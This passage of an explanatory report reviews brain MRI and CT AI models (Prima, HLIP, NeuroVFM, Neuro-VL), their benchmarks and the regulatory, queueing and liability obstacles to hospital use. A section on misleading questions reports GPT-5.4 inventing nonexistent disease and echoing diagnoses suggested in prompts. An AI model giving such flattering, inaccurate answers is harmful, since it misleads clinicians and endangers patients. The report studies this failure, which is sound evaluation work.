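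In four of HLIP's 12 layers, every token interacts with every other token in the study, which takes about 138 million interactions per layer. In the other eight, tokens interact only within their own sequence, which takes about 14 million per layer. The layers repeat a pattern of two within sequences, then one across the study. A bright patch on FLAIR can therefore affect how the network processes the diffusion image, and the result can affect how it processes the FLAIR image a few layers later.

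The pattern also improves accuracy. Zhao and colleagues tested versions with zero, four and 12 study-wide layers, and the version with four worked best. The version with 12 is the most flexible, but it has to learn from the data how a study divides into sequences.

Training HLIP took about a day on eight L40 processors, compared with 50 days for Prima on eight of the closely related L40S processors. HLIP was faster partly because it started from a network already trained on ordinary pictures.

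The researchers then compared HLIP with a retrained Prima and with a plain transformer that pools all the tokens in every layer. All three learned from the same Michigan studies. The comparison used the zero-shot test on public scans described earlier:

| Task | Guessing | Prima | Plain transformer | HLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diseased or healthy (mean of four diseases) | 50% | 75.9% | 75.6% | 84.5% |
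| Which of three tumor types | 33% | 42.8% | 45.7% | 63.3% |
| Which of four diseases, or healthy | 20% | 31.6% | 43.4% | 63.9% |

(All figures are balanced accuracies.)

HLIP's lead is large, though its scores depend somewhat on how the researchers phrase the disease description. Across five wordings, it averaged 63.4% on the last task, with a spread of 3.8 points.

The plain transformer's results are more surprising. In the Michigan group's earlier tests, a plain transformer scored 4.5 points below Prima, which seemed to support Prima's two-step design. This time, a plain transformer did about as well as Prima on the first task and better on the other two. The earlier one worked from Prima's compressed tokens, while this one worked from the images and had already been trained on ordinary pictures. Prima's compression may therefore have hurt its performance more than the group realized,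 although nobody has tested the effect of compression by itself.

Zhao and colleagues also trained simple classifiers on HLIP's embeddings for the 52 MRI diagnoses and tested them on about 23,000 studies from one year of Michigan patients. HLIP did consistently better than the plain transformer. They did not include Prima in that test, but the group's next article included both Prima and HLIP.

### NeuroVFM learns without reports

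Prima and HLIP learn mainly what radiologists write down. Kondepudi, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *Health system learning enables generalist neuroimaging models*, removed the reports from this stage of training. Their model, NeuroVFM, learned from 5.24 million MRI and CT volumes (three-dimensional images, such as a single MRI sequence) from 566,915 studies, about half of them CT. According to the November 2025 preprint, about 122,000 studies had no report, so Prima's method would have had to discard them.

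NeuroVFM learns by predicting hidden parts of a scan, about 85% of the blocks in each volume according to the preprint. Sometimes it has to predict the deep structures from the face, scalp and outer brain, and sometimes the reverse. The visible and hidden blocks all come from the patient's head, so the model can't score well by predicting empty air.

Three networks take part. A student network turns the visible blocks *x* into embeddings. A predictor takes these, along with the positions of the hidden blocks, and estimates the embeddings of the hidden blocks *y*. A teacher network processes the whole volume and supplies the correct answers. With *E* for the student, *P* for the predictor and *T* for the teacher, training reduces

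ℓ( *P*(*E*(*x*), positions) − *T*(*y*) )

averaged over the hidden blocks, where ℓ(*d*) is *d*²/2 for differences smaller than 1 and |*d*| − ½ for larger ones. A difference of 0.6 costs 0.18, while a difference of 3 costs 2.5 instead of the 4.5 it would cost under plain squaring, so a few bad predictions don't dominate.

The networks could reduce this loss to zero by giving every block the same embedding, which would be useless. To discourage that, training directly adjusts only the student. After each step, the teacher's parameters move slightly toward the student's, so the teacher is a slow-moving average of earlier students.

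A model can instead be trained to predict the brightness of the hidden blocks, but then part of its training goes toward unpredictable noise and fine texture. Kondepudi and colleagues trained such a model with the same data and type of network, and its AUROC was 1.55 points lower.

A full training run took fewer than 1,000 processor-hours, about a tenth of what Prima needed.

### NeuroVFM against Prima

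The group tested NeuroVFM on patients from almost the same one-year period as Prima's test, with a longer list of 74 MRI and 82 CT diagnoses. Using only the images, NeuroVFM had a mean AUROC of 92.5% on MRI and 92.7% on CT.

NeuroVFM's 92.5% can't be compared directly with Prima's headline 92.0%, because Prima had patients' histories for that result and the diagnoses were different. When Kondepudi and colleagues gave both models the same studies, labels and type of classifier, NeuroVFM scored 3.87 points higher (95% confidence interval 3.53 to 4.21), which puts Prima at about 88.6%. NeuroVFM put about a third fewer pairs of patients in the wrong order.

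The same experiment casts doubt on Prima's lead over general models. In the original tests, Prima scored 2.1 points higher than the best general model, but the general models were tested using only a crude average over all the slices. This time, the classifier could learn which parts of the study to weigh most. Over all 156 diagnoses, NeuroVFM led DINOv3, a model trained on 1.7 billion ordinary images, by only 2.24 points, and BiomedCLIP, one of the models originally compared with Prima, by 2.88 points.

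Those two margins combine CT and MRI, while the margin over Prima is for MRI alone. DINOv3 could have done as badly as Prima on MRI only if it was less than 0.8 points behind NeuroVFM on CT. That seems unlikely, so a model with no special medical training probably beat Prima on this test. Kondepudi and colleagues write that the largest margins were over the models trained on internet data, but the margin they report over Prima is larger.

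The new classifier may have suited Prima badly. Prima reduces a study to ten lists of numbers, whereas DINOv3 provides many for each slice, which gave the classifier much more data to use. Even if that explains the result, it points to the same weakness in Prima, that it compresses too much too early.

NeuroVFM's lead over HLIP was much smaller, at 0.98 points across both types of scan. On MRI, NeuroVFM did significantly better in five of 18 disease categories and HLIP in one, inflammatory disease. Most of the improvement over Prima therefore seems to come from changes already present in HLIP. Dropping the reports improved performance only slightly on diagnoses that reports normally mention.

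It mattered far more for a disease that radiologists don't usually diagnose from a scan. The researchers trained classifiers to detect Alzheimer's disease on one public dataset and tested them on two others:

| Test dataset | NeuroVFM | HLIP |
|---|---|---|
| AIBL | 93.5% | 76.2% |
| OASIS-1 | 88.1% | 69.1% |

These are AUROCs, and the gaps of 17 and 19 points are good evidence that training a model to match reports makes it capture too little of the information that the reports leave out.

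The article also helps answer an open question about Prima, whether its score benefited from overlap between training and test patients. Kondepudi and colleagues found that 34.7% of the MRI patients in the test year also had scans in the training data. When they removed those patients' studies and repeated the tests, the models' results and ranking hardly changed. Prima was one of those models, so the overlap probably didn't inflate its score by much.

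### Written findings and a week of live scans

The group connected NeuroVFM to Qwen3-14B, an open language model, to produce text. A small network first condenses each volume into 64 tokens, which the language model processes much as it processes words. Kondepudi and colleagues trained the combined system on about 270,000 studies paired with summaries of their reports. The system writes a list of important findings rather than a full radiology report.

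The researchers compared these lists with ones from OpenAI's GPT-5 (August 2025) and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) on 300 studies. A separate language model used each list to classify the study as unremarkable, routine or urgent. Its classifications were correct more often with NeuroVFM's lists, by 11.0 percentage points over GPT-5's and 20.3 over Claude's. It was correct more than 96% of the time when given the radiologists' own findings, so most of the errors came from the lists and not from the classification.

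About 10% of NeuroVFM's key findings were wrong, compared with 20% of GPT-5's. NeuroVFM also invented fewer findings and confused left and right less often. Three experts who didn't know which model had written which list preferred NeuroVFM's by more than two to one, and they agreed with each other fairly well. But all three co-wrote the article, and one of them, Hollon, counted the errors alone. NeuroVFM was also trained on Michigan's reports, so its wording may have been recognizable.

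The general models were also at a disadvantage. They accept only two-dimensional images, so the group gave them every other slice from at most 15 sequences for GPT-5 and four for Claude. This probably made little difference for GPT-5, since increasing the number of sequences from five to 15 had barely improved its results. Claude's score is harder to interpret because the model received at most four sequences.

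In January 2026, the group ran a one-week test of a kind Prima never had. NeuroVFM and GPT-5 wrote findings for all 1,155 head and neck imaging studies in the health system, but no one used the output for care. A language model flagged the lists of findings that might contain something critical, and doctors used only those lists to decide which patients were urgent.

With NeuroVFM's lists, this process identified 134 of the 155 patients with a critical finding, a sensitivity of 86.5%, and raised only 13 false alarms. Its balanced accuracy was 92.6%, compared with 71.2% for GPT-5, which missed about half of the critical cases.

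NeuroVFM raised impressively few false alarms, but it missed 21 patients in a week, or about three a day. In each case it left the critical finding off its list, so the doctors reading the list couldn't have caught it. Kondepudi and colleagues accept that the system isn't yet good enough to screen scans by itself.

### Neuro-VL

The November 2026 article *A frontier machine intelligence for human neuroimaging* describes Neuro-VL, a model that answers questions about a scan in ordinary language. Zhao and colleagues assembled 961,683 MRI and CT studies, dating from 1995 to 2025, from about 440,000 patients. They held back studies from July 2025 onward for testing and removed the same patients' earlier studies from the training data.

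For this model, the group returned to training on reports. Its image network is a larger version of HLIP with 24 layers and a third level of attention, within groups of neighboring slices. It learns by matching each study with its report in two ways. One embedding must match the whole summary, and another must match a single randomly chosen sentence. The second task pushes the network to encode individual findings, which it might miss if it only matched whole summaries.

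The researchers then connected this network to Qwen3-8B and trained the combined model on 740,000 questions and answers that OpenAI's GPT-5 models had written from the radiology reports. Brain imaging experts asked each early version questions and found that small changes in wording could alter its answers, and that it sometimes described diffusion images when it had received none.

The final version therefore always first lists the scans it has, then describes what each one shows, and then answers. This makes its answers easier to check, but Zhao and colleagues caution that the written reasoning may not reflect how the model reached its conclusion.

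They tested three skills: saying where an abnormality is, describing what it looks like, and naming the disease. The 31,975 questions covered scans from Michigan and from 24 public datasets, with tumors, strokes, bleeds, multiple sclerosis and injuries among the conditions. Where a dataset included radiology reports, GPT-5 models wrote multiple-choice questions with six options, so guessing would give about 17%. These are some of the results from such datasets:

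| Scans and task | Neuro-VL | GPT-5.4 | Gemma 4 | NeuroVFM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan MRI: disease | 81% | 58% | 52% | 58% |
| Michigan CT: location | 91% | 58% | 67% | 56% |
| Michigan CT: description | 95% | 81% | 78% | 61% |
| Michigan CT: disease | 85% | 61% | 60% | 56% |
| Public CT (CTRG): location | 89% | 72% | 71% | 61% |
| Public CT (CTRG): description | 96% | 85% | 82% | 71% |
| Public CT (CTRG): disease | 85% | 64% | 58% | 61% |

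GPT-5.4 is an OpenAI model from March 2026, and Gemma 4 is an open model from Google DeepMind. Across 17 combinations of task and dataset, Neuro-VL beat each of them on 16, by an average of 15.9 and 16.9 points respectively. Neuro-VL scored about as high on outside CT scans as on Michigan's own, which is much more encouraging than Prima's uneven results on public data.

NeuroVFM scored lower on all 17, by an average of 23 points, but this exaggerates how much worse it is at interpreting images. It can't answer questions, so GPT-5.4 had to choose an answer based on NeuroVFM's list of findings. If the list didn't mention the feature in question, GPT-5.4 could do little more than guess. NeuroVFM therefore scored 58% here despite its AUROC of 92.5% on MRI diagnoses, and the two numbers aren't comparable. Prima wasn't included in this test.

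Neuro-VL did worse than general models on some tests using public MRI scans. On 130 questions about the location of gliomas in the BraTS collection, it was right 85% of the time, while GPT-5.4 scored 99% and Gemma 4 scored 100%. It identified 64% of BraTS meningiomas, compared with 66% for GPT-5.4. The general models may have trained on BraTS, a well-known public dataset, which would inflate their scores. BraTS images also have the skull removed, which may have made the task harder for Neuro-VL.

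Neuro-VL did particularly well on children's scans from Michigan, answering 89.2% of questions correctly, compared with 61.8% for GPT-5.4. A university hospital sees many rare childhood conditions, and few scans of them are public.

Neuro-VL can also write a full report. Across 3,933 studies, an AI judge preferred its reports 2.4 times as often as GPT-5.4's. The judge compares each report with the radiologist's and ignores minor findings. Its preferences matched those of three experts only moderately, with a correlation of 0.55, but agreement among the experts wasn't much higher, at 0.64. The judge is therefore good enough to compare the models overall, but it can't establish whether a given report is safe to use.

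### Comparing scans over time

Prima can't compare a scan with an earlier one, but Neuro-VL can. Zhao and colleagues trained Neuro-VL further on 230,000 examples that used an earlier and a later study of the same patient. They tested it on 734 pairs from Michigan:

| Question | Neuro-VL | Best general model |
|---|---|---|
| What changed on the images? | 87.5% | 81.6% (GPT-5.4) |
| Is the disease getting better or worse? | 96.9% | 86.5% (GPT-5.4) |
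| What treatment took place in between? | 80.3% | 68.9% (Gemma 4) |

The gap between Neuro-VL and GPT-5.4 is smaller on the first question than on most single-study tasks, perhaps because large changes are easy to see when both scans are available. For reports on pairs of scans, the judge preferred Neuro-VL to GPT-5.4 by a ratio of only 1.4 to 1.

Neuro-VL is worse at measuring, with estimates of tumor size off by an average of 7 to 9 millimeters in each direction. That may be tolerable for a tumor 5 centimeters across, but a 1-centimeter tumor could nearly double in width and the change would still fall within that margin. The shortened reports leave out sizes, so a model trained to match scans with them learns little about measuring.

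### General models and misleading questions

Doctors can mislead a model that converses with them. Zhao and colleagues gave 320 scans that radiologists had reported as normal to Neuro-VL and GPT-5.4, and asked about the scans in three ways. The first question was neutral, the second assumed that the patient had an abnormality such as an abscess, and the third also gave its location.

| Wording | Neuro-VL | GPT-5.4 |
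|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 96.1% | 87.7% |
| Assumes a disease | 95.6% | 64.1% |
| Assumes a disease and its location | 97.3% | 51.4% |

The figures are the share of answers that didn't claim a serious abnormality. With the most suggestive wording, GPT-5.4 described a nonexistent disease in almost half of its answers, although its instructions were to check whether the images supported the question.

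A second test used 246 scans with a real tumor or stroke. GPT-5.4's interpretation was correct 99.6% of the time when the question named the right disease, but 44.5% when it named the wrong one. Neuro-VL's accuracy fell from 95.1% to 90.2%. GPT-5.4's answers tended to match the disease named in the question, so its near-perfect score with the right disease is little evidence of how well it reads scans.

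Neuro-VL had an advantage here because its training included questions about findings the patient didn't have. Resisting such questions is useful however a model learns to do it, but the makers of a general model could add similar training. The gap was smaller when the misleading information came as background, such as the patient's symptoms, before a neutral question. GPT-5.4 then gave a compatible interpretation in 70 to 86% of cases and Neuro-VL in 87 to 96%.

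Medical training alone doesn't make a model good at reading CT scans. MedGemma 1.5, a small medical model from Google, scored 34% on the diseases in Michigan's CT scans. Two other medical models, LLaVA-Med 1.5 and RadFM, scored 18% and 16%, about the same as guessing. Qwen3-VL, a large general model, scored 52%.

These scores apply only to the model versions tested. GPT-5 and GPT-5.4 were evaluated on different tests, so their results can't be used to measure how much OpenAI's models improved in between. GPT-5.4 was also run at medium reasoning effort. General models have been improving quickly, so its scores are a poor guide to what models released in late 2026 can do.

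### BrainIAC and Brainfound

Two models from other groups learn in similar ways to the Michigan models but are hard to compare with them. BrainIAC, like NeuroVFM, learned from scans without labels, but it had only about 49,000, roughly a hundredth as many as NeuroVFM. Its tasks, such as estimating brain age and survival, are not ones radiologists normally report on, so they have no equivalent among Prima's 52 labels. A model could be good at spotting a fresh stroke but poor at forecasting survival, or the reverse.

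Scores can be hard to compare even when models perform the same task. Prima's age estimates were off by 5.6 years on average, and NeuroVFM's by 2.8 years in the preprint. But Prima was tested on hospital patients of all ages, many with brain disease, while NeuroVFM was tested on a public dataset of healthy people. The smaller error may be due as much to the easier scans as to a better model. A BrainIAC score from yet another group of people would have the same problem.

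Brainfound is closer to Neuro-VL, because it learned from CT and MRI images together with reports. But it learned from slices, while the Michigan models take in a whole study. A slice-based model's accuracy can depend heavily on which slices are used. In the HLIP experiments, Zhao and colleagues tested whether ConceptCLIP, a medical model that accepts only single slices, could tell four diseases and healthy brains apart. Its balanced accuracy was 31.6% when they averaged over all the slices, and 50.8% when they used only slices that experts had marked as showing the disease. That 19-point gap could easily hide any real difference between a slice-based model and one that handles whole studies.

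### What became of Prima's design

The later models kept Prima's data strategy and replaced most of its network:

| | Prima | HLIP | NeuroVFM | Neuro-VL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scans | MRI | MRI or CT | MRI and CT | MRI and CT |
| Separate compression step | Yes | No | No | No |
| How sequences combine | After compression | Repeatedly, in four layers | Only in the classifier or language model | Repeatedly, in four layers |
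| What it learns from first | Shortened reports | Shortened reports | Hidden parts of scans | Shortened reports |
| Output | Scores | Scores | Scores and lists of findings | Written answers and reports |

All three successors use the hospital's archive without asking radiologists to choose the best images. The group also still uses language models to shorten reports and extract diagnoses. This part of Prima has lasted best, probably because it made it practical to train on hundreds of thousands of studies and because a newer language model can easily replace the old one.

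HLIP and Neuro-VL also retain the idea that a network should reflect how a study divides into sequences, but they don't require compressing each sequence first. All three newer models omit the autoencoder and the extra loss that kept a patient's sequences together. The main benefit of both had been faster training, and the newer models train much faster without them.

It remains unsettled whether these models should learn from radiology reports. NeuroVFM learned without them and detected signs of disease that they omit, but the group went back to reports for Neuro-VL a few months later. Training a model to match scans with text makes obvious sense if the model must also produce text. A model could also learn first by predicting hidden parts of scans and then from reports, which is close to what NeuroVFM's version with a language model already does.

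Later systems replace Prima's fixed table of priorities and specialists with language models that judge urgency from written findings. This is more flexible, since a language model can take account of a bleed's size or the patient's symptoms. The effect on referrals is harder to assess. Neuro-VL can recommend a specialist in conversation, and in one example it refers a child with a brainstem tumor to neurosurgery and neuro-oncology, but Zhao and colleagues report no score for such advice.

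## What stands between Prima and hospital use

As far as the group's publications show, Prima is still a research model. Neither the preprint by Lyu and colleagues nor the university's announcement mentions a live trial, an application to a regulator or a company that sells it. Outside partners can find Prima in the university's catalog of inventions, under the title *Analyzing Clinical Neuroimaging Data using Artificial Intelligence*. The entry lists Hollon as the inventor but no licensee.

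The entry oversells Prima. It gives the growth rate of Michigan's own archive, a doubling every six years, as the growth in worldwide demand for MRI. A hospital would still have to connect Prima to its archive, choose a threshold for each diagnosis and check the results on its own patients, despite the entry's claim of "plug-and-play flexibility". The version that scored 92.0% also needs two OpenAI models to process patients' histories.

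The code is easier to get, because the MLiNS Laboratory, Hollon's group, lists Prima among its public repositories on the code-sharing site GitHub. In the December 2025 preprint, the group also promised to release the trained model "for investigational use only under an MIT license". That wording is odd because an MIT license normally allows any use, including commercial use. In any case, a copyright license doesn't give a hospital regulatory permission to use the model on patients.

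The group has released trained versions of its later models. MLiNS Lab's *NeuroVFM* (2025), a collection on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, includes the image network, the language model and separate classifiers for MRI and CT. Zhao and colleagues have also released Neuro-VL. NeuroVFM diagnosed MRI studies better than Prima in the group's own comparison, so anyone developing a hospital product today would have good reason to start from a later model. Prima itself may never go through the steps below, but its successors would face most of them.

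### Exams first, then supervised practice

*A clinical certification pathway for generalist medical AI systems* (Rajpurkar and Topol, 2025) describes a pathway modeled on the training of doctors. In the first stage, developers check a system's basic competence with standardized tests and scenarios. Lyu and colleagues place their work at this stage and aimed to show only that Prima has "a foundation of medical knowledge".

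A similar proposal, for licensing AI that provides primary care, gives an idea of what could come next. The researcher Bergman described it in an interview with Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania. The AI would first have to score at least as well as the median human candidate on all three parts of the US medical licensing exam, and pass any relevant specialist exams. It would then work under supervision in a clinic, as new doctors do.

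Nobody can yet say whether Prima has passed an exam of this kind, because no radiologists read the test studies alongside it, so there is no median human score for it to beat.

Prima would at least be easier to examine than a chatbot because its output is always a fixed list of scores, even though the scans it reads vary endlessly. Neuro-VL must also handle any question a doctor might type. In a paper on generative AI, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) wrote that it may be "unreasonable to evaluate every conceivable input", according to DHInsights, a trade site. DHInsights suggests that regulation could combine exam-style tests with supervised pilots, periodic re-evaluation and a defined scope of practice.

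Live pilots matter because a model can do worse on live scans than on selected studies. In the November 2025 preprint by Kondepudi and colleagues, triage based on GPT-5's findings had a balanced accuracy of 83.0% on selected studies, against 93.5% for NeuroVFM. In the later one-week test on live scans, GPT-5 fell to 71.2%, while NeuroVFM scored 92.6%. The two tests judged urgency differently, so they don't measure the drop precisely. Even after the live test, the researchers stressed that NeuroVFM was a research tool, not an approved device, according to AZoLifeSciences' *Hospital-Trained AI Outperforms GPT-5 At Reading Brain Scans* (2026).

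It isn't clear who would run such a certification system. RAPS's *Experts propose new framework for overseeing GenAI* mentions the FDA and a new public-private national board as candidates. Meanwhile, a company that wanted to sell Prima would have to follow the ordinary rules for medical devices.

### US and European rules

*Confidence-Gated Cloud-Edge Cascade Triage via Variational Risk Minimization for Medical Imaging* (2026), which describes another triage model, names two possible routes to FDA authorization. Under the first, 510(k), a company shows that its product is as safe and effective as a similar one already on the market. The second, De Novo, is for new types of product with low or moderate risk.

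The FDA treats triage software differently from diagnostic software. Triage software may alert a doctor or move a scan up the worklist, but it may not mark a spot on the image or remove a scan from the queue. Radiologists still read every scan as usual. Software that detects or characterizes a disease can influence how doctors read the scan, so the FDA often expects a study of how well they perform with and without it.

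Prima's urgency score fits the triage category fairly well, but its diagnoses and its maps of important regions go beyond that category. A company might therefore begin with the urgency score for a few emergencies and leave the other functions switched off.

That would also resemble products the FDA has already cleared. In *A Quantitative Framework to Predict Wait-Time Impacts Due to AI-Triage Devices* (2025), Mastrianni, Deshpande and two colleagues, who all work at the FDA, count more than 87 AI triage products that the agency has cleared over the past decade. They note that most of these products look for a single disease.

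A model for 52 diagnoses needs much more evidence. Suppose its maker wants to measure a sensitivity of about 90% to within five percentage points either way. That takes about 138 patients with the disease:

*n* = 1.96² × 0.9 × 0.1 / 0.05² ≈ 138

Prima's maker would have to find 138 patients for each diagnosis it wanted to claim, while the maker of a single-disease tool has to do this only once. Michigan would need about three years to supply 138 studies of Dandy–Walker malformation.

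False alarms also add up. If each of the 52 predictions has the same specificity and they err independently, the share of healthy patients who get at least one false flag is 1 − specificity⁵²:

| Specificity of each prediction | Healthy patients with at least one false flag |
|---|---|
| 95% | 93% |
| 99% | 41% |
| 99.9% | 5% |

Real errors tend to cluster in the same patients, so the true shares would be lower. Still, a specificity that is fine for a single-disease tool could make a 52-disease tool nearly unusable. The maker would have to report how many healthy patients get any flag, as well as the results for each disease.

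Narrow tools are easier to justify. In September 2026, a panel of neuroradiologists and Alzheimer's doctors gave conditional support to AI that looks for ARIA, according to Imaging Technology News' *AI May Help Detect ARIA on MRI During Alzheimer's Therapy* (2026). ARIA is swelling or small bleeds in the brain, a known side effect of certain Alzheimer's drugs. With ARIA, doctors know which patients are at risk and what to look for, whereas Prima is meant for anyone who has a brain MRI.

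Updates are also an obstacle, because a company normally has to apply to the FDA again if it changes a cleared product in a way that could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness. The FDA also lets companies submit a plan in advance that describes the changes they intend to make and how they will test them. For Prima, such a plan might cover retraining on newer scans or adjusting a threshold. A 53rd diagnosis would be harder to include, because it would change what the product is for.

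In the European Union, an independent body generally must review software that informs diagnosis before it goes on sale. The software's risk class rises with the harm a wrong decision could cause, and a tool that ranks possible strokes and hemorrhages could easily be placed in one of the higher classes. The EU's AI Act adds requirements for such products, including rules on data quality, record-keeping and human oversight.

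### Three seconds in a wait of two days

Prima takes less than three seconds per study, while the average Michigan report took more than 54 hours in 2024, so making Prima ten times faster would make no practical difference.

Radiologists' time is the scarce resource. If a radiologist spends 15 minutes on each study, the 29,438 studies of the test year take about 7,360 hours, which is full-time work for four or five people. With Prima, radiologists still have to read every study. Prima can only change the order of the studies, alert someone before the report is ready or affect how long each reading takes.

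A quick score would most clearly speed up care for an outpatient with an unsuspected emergency, like the weekend patient with a subdural hematoma described earlier. If the score arrived while the patient was still in the scanner, technicians could also ask a radiologist whether to add contrast.

In other cases the score would change little. When a patient arrives with an obvious stroke, the stroke team looks at the images as they appear. A patient with a stable, slow-growing tumor gains nothing from a same-day report if the next appointment is three weeks away. Prima also cannot shorten the wait for the scan itself.

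### Who moves up and who moves back

Mastrianni and colleagues built multi-QuCAD, a model of this trade-off. They used formulas and simulations in four scenarios with two to nine diseases. They measured the wait from when a scan enters the queue until a doctor first opens it.

The simplest version has one radiologist who finishes each study before starting the next. Let *S* be the average reading time, *ρ* the share of the time that the radiologist is busy, and *f* the share of studies that the software flags. If scans arrive at random and reading times follow the usual textbook distribution (exponential), the average waits are

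no sorting: *ρS* / (1 − *ρ*)

flagged studies: *ρS* / (1 − *fρ*)

other studies: *ρS* / [(1 − *fρ*)(1 − *ρ*)]

With 15-minute readings and a fifth of studies flagged, this gives:

| Radiologist busy | No sorting | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of the time | 15 min | 8 min | 17 min |
| 90% of the time | 135 min | 16 min | 165 min |

Triage helps a great deal when the queue is long, but little when it is short. Sorting doesn't change the average wait across all patients, though, so shortening one patient's wait lengthens someone else's.

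That is usually a good trade. In the busy department, a type of emergency that the software catches 90% of the time waits 31 minutes on average instead of 135. One that the software never flags waits 165 minutes, half an hour longer than without the software. The average wait for a disease gets shorter if the software flags it more often than it flags studies in general, which here means more than 20% of the time.

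Mastrianni and colleagues found the same pattern in brain imaging, where AI tools shortened waits for patients with the diseases they targeted but could substantially delay patients with other urgent diseases. They also compared two ways of combining several tools. One moves all flagged scans to the front in order of arrival. The other puts scans flagged for the most time-sensitive disease first, which saves those patients more time but makes the rest wait longer.

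A broad model would push back fewer emergencies than a tool built for one condition. A tool that moves patients with blocked arteries up the queue pushes back patients with hemorrhages. The hospital can buy a second tool for hemorrhages, but then it has to decide how the two should interact. Prima covers both and rates every study on one scale, though it could still push back emergencies that aren't on its list of conditions.

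These waits come from a model with a single radiologist, which the researchers chose to estimate the largest likely effects. They also assumed that AI doesn't change how long a reading takes. If checking Prima's output saved one minute per study, the 15-minute readings in the busy department would fall to 14, and the average wait for everyone would drop from 135 minutes to about 74. If it added one minute, the average wait would rise to 384 minutes. Nobody has published a measurement of Prima's effect on reading times.

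### Reordering in a real department

In a study published in 2021, Thomas O'Neill and colleagues tested the idea at a busy academic hospital, using commercial software that looked for bleeding on head CT scans. At first, a pop-up window on a side monitor alerted radiologists to suspicious scans. Later, suspicious scans were marked in the worklist, and finally the department moved the marked scans up the queue.

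The pop-ups and the marks made no measurable difference to waits, but the reordering did. With it, flagged scans waited about 12 minutes and unflagged ones about 15, after adjustment for queue length. The gain was largest for inpatient and outpatient scans that doctors had ordered as routine, which normally have low priority.

The three-minute gain is small, as the queueing formulas predict for a hospital that already reads its scans quickly. The same software could save much more time where scans wait for days. The study compared different periods at one hospital, so other changes over those months may have contributed to the gain. It measured waits rather than patients' recovery, and covered only one disease on CT. The most useful lesson for Prima is that the department had to change how it worked to benefit from correct predictions.

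Most UK departments that use AI to help interpret images reported no effect on their workload.

### False alarms and over-reliance

Hollon calls Prima a "co-pilot" in the university's announcement by Fromson, and those who favor adoption can point out that a radiologist would still read every scan. On this view, missing a hemorrhage, which can kill the patient, is worse than raising a false alarm, which wastes a few minutes.

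That defense works only if radiologists keep judging each scan for themselves. Suppose a radiologist misses 5% of cases of some disease and Prima misses 10%. If their misses are independent, both will miss the same case only 0.5% of the time. If the radiologist starts to trust Prima's low scores and stops looking, the team misses 10%, twice as many as the radiologist alone. Prima also learned from radiologists' reports, so it probably tends to miss the same cases they do, which would put the team's miss rate above 0.5% even when the radiologist reads every scan carefully.

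A hospital could reduce this risk by hiding the diagnoses until the radiologist has written a first opinion, but it would then lose much of any time saved on reading. It could also use only the urgency score, although a radiologist who finds a scan at the bottom of the list may take that as a sign that it is normal too.

Prima can also be misled, because one version receives the patient's history. Zhao and colleagues gave Neuro-VL and GPT-5.4 normal scans with background that suggested a problem, such as symptoms or a suspected disease. Depending on the type of background, Neuro-VL avoided inventing a serious abnormality in 94 to 99.7% of cases, and GPT-5.4 in 73 to 89%. Both models did worse when the question gave the wrong location for a real tumor or stroke. Neuro-VL located it correctly 91.5% of the time, and GPT-5.4 57.7%.

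The Michigan group doesn't report testing whether a misleading patient history can make Prima flag a tumor on a healthy scan. This would be easy to test by pairing healthy patients' scans with histories from patients who have tumors, then counting how often the tumor scores rise above the threshold.

### Who is responsible, and who pays

One obstacle is deciding who is liable if Prima contributes to a missed diagnosis. Bressman and colleagues propose in *JAMA Internal Medicine* that liability should depend on how independently the AI works, according to Medical Dialogues' *From Software to Practitioner*. The supervising clinician and the hospital would be liable for high-risk or restricted functions. The developer would be liable, including for malpractice, when a system has some autonomy in lower-risk work. The proposal's supporters expect clear rules to let insurers cover medical AI.

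Under this scheme, the radiologist and the hospital would be responsible for Prima, since it only advises. They might reasonably object that they can't check how it reached a score. A hospital that downloaded the public version would be in a weaker position still, because the standard MIT license disclaims all liability on the developers' part. A company that sold and supported Prima could share some of the risk, which is one reason free code rarely goes straight into clinical use.

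Payment is difficult for a similar reason. Mahajan and Powell (2025), in *Generalist medical AI reimbursement challenges and opportunities*, argue that current payment systems have trouble capturing the value of AI that does several complex tasks. An insurer can price a tool that finds one kind of stroke sooner much more easily than one that occasionally speeds up treatment for dozens of conditions and does nothing visible for most patients. One solution they examine is value-based payment, which ties the money to results. But that requires evidence of better results, which hospitals can't gather until they use the tool.

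The computing would be cheap, since one processor can handle all of Michigan's brain MRI studies. Most of the cost would come from connecting Prima to hospital systems, monitoring it and following up on its false alarms. A hospital might pay for this from its own budget if Prima saved radiologists enough time, which is another reason to measure reading times.

### Rural patients

The strongest argument for adoption may be that patients often wait a long time without it. *Confidence-Gated Cloud-Edge Cascade Triage via Variational Risk Minimization for Medical Imaging* argues this for places where access to a specialist is the main bottleneck in emergency care. It also calls for tests on patients of varied age, sex, race and origin, and for continued monitoring after clearance.

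Among rural patients whose scans go to Michigan's own radiologists, Prima would help only those with an urgent condition. Someone in the Upper Peninsula with a routine scan might wait longer than now, because the worklist would sort by disease and not by how long people from that area usually wait. A hospital could close the gap in waiting times without AI by giving extra priority to scans that had already waited several days.

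A small hospital with an MRI scanner but no brain specialist could gain more, because a general radiologist there could use Prima's scores to decide which scans to send to a specialist that day. But such hospitals have the fewest people to catch the model's mistakes. The licensing plan that Bergman described to Penn LDI has the same problem. The AI would need supervision before it could work alone, but the plan's example is a rural clinic that has lost most or all of its doctors and would have almost nobody to supervise it. Specialists elsewhere could do so remotely, but that would take time from the same radiologists whose shortage created the demand for Prima.
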